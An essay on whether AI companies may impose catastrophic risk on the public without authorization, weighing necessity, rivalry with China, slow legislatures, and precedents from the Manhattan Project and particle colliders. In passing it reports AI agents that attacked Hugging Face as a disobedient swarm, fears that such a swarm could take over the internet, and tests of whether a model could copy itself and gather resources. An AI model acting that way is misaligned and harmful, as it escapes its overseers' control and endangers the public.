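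Geary had a good excuse because the fire was close, he hadn't started it, he had no time for a meeting, and the house would probably have burned down anyway. AI developers who plead necessity need similar facts. Amodei (2026) gives two of their main reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: if companies like his held back, people would lose the benefits of AI, or authoritarian governments would end up controlling it. Developers also say that other companies would build it less carefully, and that legislatures move too slowly to decide in time.

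### Would someone else build it anyway?

A developer may say that stopping would achieve nothing, because its rivals would build the same systems. That is a weak excuse by itself, since a burglar isn't excused because someone else would have robbed the house. The excuse is stronger if the developer would do less damage than whoever took its place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that a careful company can make others more careful. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

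If a bus driver collapses at the wheel, a passenger who can drive may take over without holding a vote. Similarly, if Anthropic's existence lowered the risk of catastrophe from, say, 12 per cent to 10 per cent, the company would hardly have needed permission to exist. But nobody can measure the real figures. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy makes others race faster towards a safety standard that is still badly inadequate.

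The passenger should also stop the bus as soon as he can. Amodei answers that Anthropic cannot stop the other companies. This may excuse a company for keeping up with its rivals, but it is a much weaker excuse for trying to lead them. Not every company can use it, either, because they can't all be more careful than the companies that would replace them.

The argument about a rival state is stronger in one respect, because Congress can stop an American company but not a Chinese one. According to Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, nobody could verify an agreement with China to slow down, so such an agreement would slow only the United States. That is a reason to stay ahead of China, but it doesn't determine how far ahead to stay or how fast to move. Even Amodei, by thezvi's account, thinks America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead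 to take reasonable precautions.

The argument also holds only if a larger chance of extinction is better than a larger chance of Chinese domination. Many Americans would probably agree that it is, but the farmer in Malawi might not. In November 2026 Amodei himself said that society should not give up self-determination or democratic legitimacy for efficiency or security, according to NDTV's *Surrendering Human Control To AI?*. He was talking about handing decisions to machines, but the principle seems to apply equally to handing them to companies.

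### Is there no time to ask?

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress may need several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacentre. He says Anthropic asked only for transparency laws at first because until recently the dangers were too unclear to legislate against precisely, and most politicians thought of AI as something like a new consumer app.

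He is right that Congress is usually slow, but it can act quickly in an emergency. It passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933, and about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks in March 2020. More importantly, Geary didn't control how fast the fire spread, whereas the companies have some control over how fast AI advances. A surgeon who anaesthetizes a patient can't then use her unconsciousness as an excuse for not asking her consent. This comparison is unfair to any single company, because none sets the industry's pace alone, but it is fairer to the companies as a group.

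Legislatures' slowness is also a reason for caution. If Congress needs years to approve something, it will probably also need years to correct a mistake. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei as saying in a podcast that representative governments might one day help write the principles for Anthropic's chatbot, but that he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. If power goes to whoever can act fastest, elected bodies will lose it whenever the technology speeds up.

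The benefits of AI may be a better reason for urgency. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But a company with a promising cancer drug isn't allowed to test it on people who haven't agreed, however many lives it might save. Amodei wants drug regulators to move faster than the seven to eight years he says they typically take, but he doesn't suggest that patients should lose the right to refuse.

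### Asking Washington for a brake

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text, which had 1,224 signatures at the time. The signatories wrote that AI development might soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

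By one count based on LinkedIn figures, the signatories were about 10 per cent of the workforce at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google. But both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording and that Altman had discussed the need to slow down with the White House. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back.

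They asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they disagreed about who should use this ability. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another company, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should set the pace, and that such decisions are impossible if the public lacks the necessary information.

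Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement was too mild. It opened by saying that a dramatically better future was possible but not guaranteed. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they began by praising how it improved commutes. Thezvi defended the vague wording because it attracted more signatures.

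Amodei went further in September, when he called for companies to slow down. He said AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a disobedient swarm could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger and would give the public more time to deliberate.

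Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that the plan suits a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron, or to apply for better-paid jobs at the company they are checking. Anthropic did begin working with evaluators, but thezvi reports that it gave them less than the employee-like access it had promised.

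According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Defenders of the companies could argue that Trump's rejection was a kind of permission, because the people building the technology told an elected president that it was dangerous and he told them to carry on.

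That is the closest any government has come to knowingly accepting the risk, but it falls well short of authorization. Trump's refusal to restrain the companies wasn't a decision that Americans should bear a particular chance of death, and he had no authority to make that decision for anyone else. Still, the appeals count in the developers' favour, because a company that asks for restraints and is refused has behaved better than one that never asked. But the appeals also make it harder for the same company to claim that nobody needs to authorize its work.

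### Who gets to judge the reasons?

Even if the developers have good reasons, someone has to decide whether those reasons justify the risk. Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of the industry, argues in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that the companies have taken this decision for themselves. They promise that superintelligence will strengthen democracy, but they won't let the public decide whether to build it. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for people around the world to elect representatives to a governance board, but it has never let them do so. Torres asks readers to imagine a fertilizer company whose chief executive announced that a new compound might kill everyone in North America. The police would step in without first considering the benefits for farmers.

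The fertilizer example shows how strange the companies' position is, but the essay overstates parts of its case. It says Amodei gives a 25 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, but his figure was for something going catastrophically wrong. It also says the public would probably vote to end the project, but two-thirds of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards to a ban. Torres uses "tyranny" to mean imposing a great danger on people without asking them. The word is odd for companies that give the public no orders, but the complaint doesn't depend on it.

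AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that many influential people at AI companies lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing for all sentient beings. If AI systems turned out to be capable of far more happiness than people, a consistent utilitarian might accept human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines. The essay cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

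Critch's figures are one man's guess. The essay mentions reports that Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, argued that AIs should replace humans, but it concedes that the utilitarians it names at today's AI companies might not endorse extinction. Amodei's published reasons are about curing people, not replacing them. The proposed remedy also worries me because the government would block the influence of people with a particular moral theory. I think the essay is right, but for a simpler reason. A few people are deciding for everyone according to values that the rest don't share, and the public would have just as much right to object if Catholics or libertarians ran all the AI companies.

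Developers can reply that most people can't judge how quickly China would catch up or whether an alignment method works. That is true, and it is why legislatures consult experts. But once experts have estimated the dangers of going ahead and of waiting, someone still has to choose which to accept, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone better at making that choice for other people. The companies' own scientists also disagree about the facts, which weakens the reply.

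### Two earlier gambles with everyone's life

Physicists on the Manhattan Project first discussed in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations reassured his colleagues. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had exceeded about three in a million.

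The physicists' written report also found ignition very unlikely, but Häggström notes that it ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. He compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed. The version of the physicists' report that he quotes dates from 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so the physicists still considered the argument incomplete after the test hadn't ignited the atmosphere.

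A few officials and scientists made the decision in secret. Most members of Congress had voted money for the project without knowing what it was for. The project had hurried because of the Nazi bomb programme, but work continued without a pause after the Nazis surrendered, two months before the test. Officials did not warn people living nearby in New Mexico, and radioactive fallout landed on them. Congress first made them eligible for compensation in 2025.

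The officials had the excuse of wartime secrecy, which AI companies lack because everyone knows they are building AI. The project's leaders also demanded far more safety than today's AI developers do. If Hubinger's 10 per cent is right, the risk from AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Compton also rejected the argument that a rival might build the bomb first, even though the rival was Nazi Germany.

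Particle colliders are a better precedent for the developers, because the physicists who built them made their case in public. In 1999 some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, and the laboratory published their report before the first collisions in 2000. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it.

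The same fears returned with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which CERN, the European physics laboratory, started in September 2008. A CERN review published that June found that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's planned research programmes. Two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop American participation. The judge dismissed the case weeks after the machine started because the United States had contributed too little for her court to have jurisdiction, and no court ever ruled on the danger.

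One estimate for the Brookhaven collider put the chance of catastrophe at no more than one in 50 million over ten years. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that, with six billion people alive, this still allowed for 120 expected deaths. But the estimate was an upper limit, and the argument from cosmic rays didn't depend on trusting the people who ran the machine.

The colliders suggest that a project with a conceivable risk to everyone can go ahead without a global vote if its builders first show publicly that the risk is tiny. CERN's member governments also backed it, although they hadn't voted on this particular danger. AI companies have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because no superintelligence has ever arisen naturally for them to examine. If LeCun could prove his estimate of the extinction risk as convincingly as the physicists proved theirs, AI companies would need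 little further permission to impose it.

### Does stopping need permission too?

Someone who expects AI to save lives can make the same objection to delaying it. Nobody has asked a woman in Lagos with an untreatable cancer whether developers should wait, although she might die if they do. If companies may not endanger her without her permission, why may anyone deprive her of a cure without it?

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a blunt version of this objection. He thinks everyone alive will die without advanced AI, so extinction would only bring those deaths forward. He adds that people who oppose risking others' lives on principle are hypocrites, because they drive to work. If they defend driving because the risk is small, he thinks they have accepted that only results matter.

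But a murderer also only brings forward an inevitable death, and nobody accepts that as a defence. The charge of hypocrisy fails too, because a patient can care about the size of a risk, accepting one in a million and refusing one in ten, without agreeing that a surgeon may operate on her whenever the total benefits to other people are large enough.

The usual reply to the symmetry objection is that imposing a danger requires consent and withholding a benefit doesn't. A chemist can decide not to develop a medicine without anyone's consent, even if people die who might have taken it, but she needs the consent of everyone who drinks the water before she puts an untested medicine in the supply. So a company that decides not to train a dangerous model wrongs nobody in Lagos, or at least not in the way it would if its model killed them.

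This reply works for a company that stops by choice, but less well for a government that makes it stop. Someone who prevents another person from throwing a rope to a drowning man has done more than fail to help. If AI would save lives as the rope would, a ban needs a justification, and Decker's side is right to demand one. But people may stop a rescue that endangers others. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people and finds someone trapped on the road. She thought he may not drive over that person, even to save the five. If his drive instead had a one-in-ten chance of killing a whole village, the villagers would surely be allowed to block the road.

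Societies let ambulances speed, which endangers pedestrians for the sake of patients. They keep the danger small and specify by law which vehicles may speed. Private drivers can't exempt themselves, even when they are taking someone to hospital.

People who reject the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them should still compare the numbers of deaths. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. By Amodei's own estimate of what a year or two could achieve, a short delay would cut the risk by much more than that, unless the risk is already very low.

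A long delay is harder to defend. Suppose waiting ten years reduced the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. That would save about 400 million expected lives, but about 620 million people would die in the meantime. By this count, waiting would be worse if AI could have saved all of them, but better if it could have saved only half. Anyone who also counts future generations has a much stronger reason to wait.

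So the objection succeeds against people who treat a permanent ban as the neutral choice, but it doesn't show that companies may go ahead. If both choices need authorization and neither has it, it seems best to choose the one that leaves the other available for longer. Delaying for a year usually does this, though not for people who die during that year. Their claim is a good reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't give OpenAI the right to make the decision.

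### What developers would still owe

Even if a developer has an excuse for going ahead without authorization, perhaps because it is more careful than its rivals and nobody will stop them all, the excuse would last only as long as those circumstances did. The developer would also still have duties to the people it exposes to the risk, much as someone who takes a neighbour's medicine in an emergency must tell the neighbour and pay for it.

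The developer should tell people how dangerous it thinks its work is and what its tests have found. Amodei argues that publishing detailed analyses of risk helps society oversee AI. thezvi says that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports often reveal things that embarrass them, but also that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it treats as the real one. Companies have good reason to withhold instructions for making weapons, but that doesn't justify hiding their estimates of the risk.

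They should also seek authorization, even if they don't expect to get it soon. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also opposes overriding most state AI laws or weakening people's right to sue. These are steps towards outside control. But he rules out a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" before any public body has considered one. He is entitled to argue against a pause, but someone who asks for permission shouldn't decide in advance which answers are acceptable.

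Keeping the choice open means avoiding irreversible steps. A developer without authorization has a strong reason not to publish a dangerous model for public download or let AI systems design their successors without supervision. Amodei says that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models with no meaningful human oversight, and he wants legal speed limits to prevent this. The tools that the July signatories asked for would also help, because a public that decided to slow down would need a way to do so.

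The hardest duty is to stop if the people exposed to the risk refuse it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would notice this in time or act on it. Even if it would, its promise depends on what Anthropic believes, not on what the people exposed have decided.

Companies could show that they accept this duty by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone, a question that thezvi attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander. A company whose only excuse is that others would build AI anyway should say yes, because the pause would stop the others too. A company that says no must be relying on AI's benefits to justify the risk, and the people who would bear that risk are entitled to decide whether the benefits are worth it.
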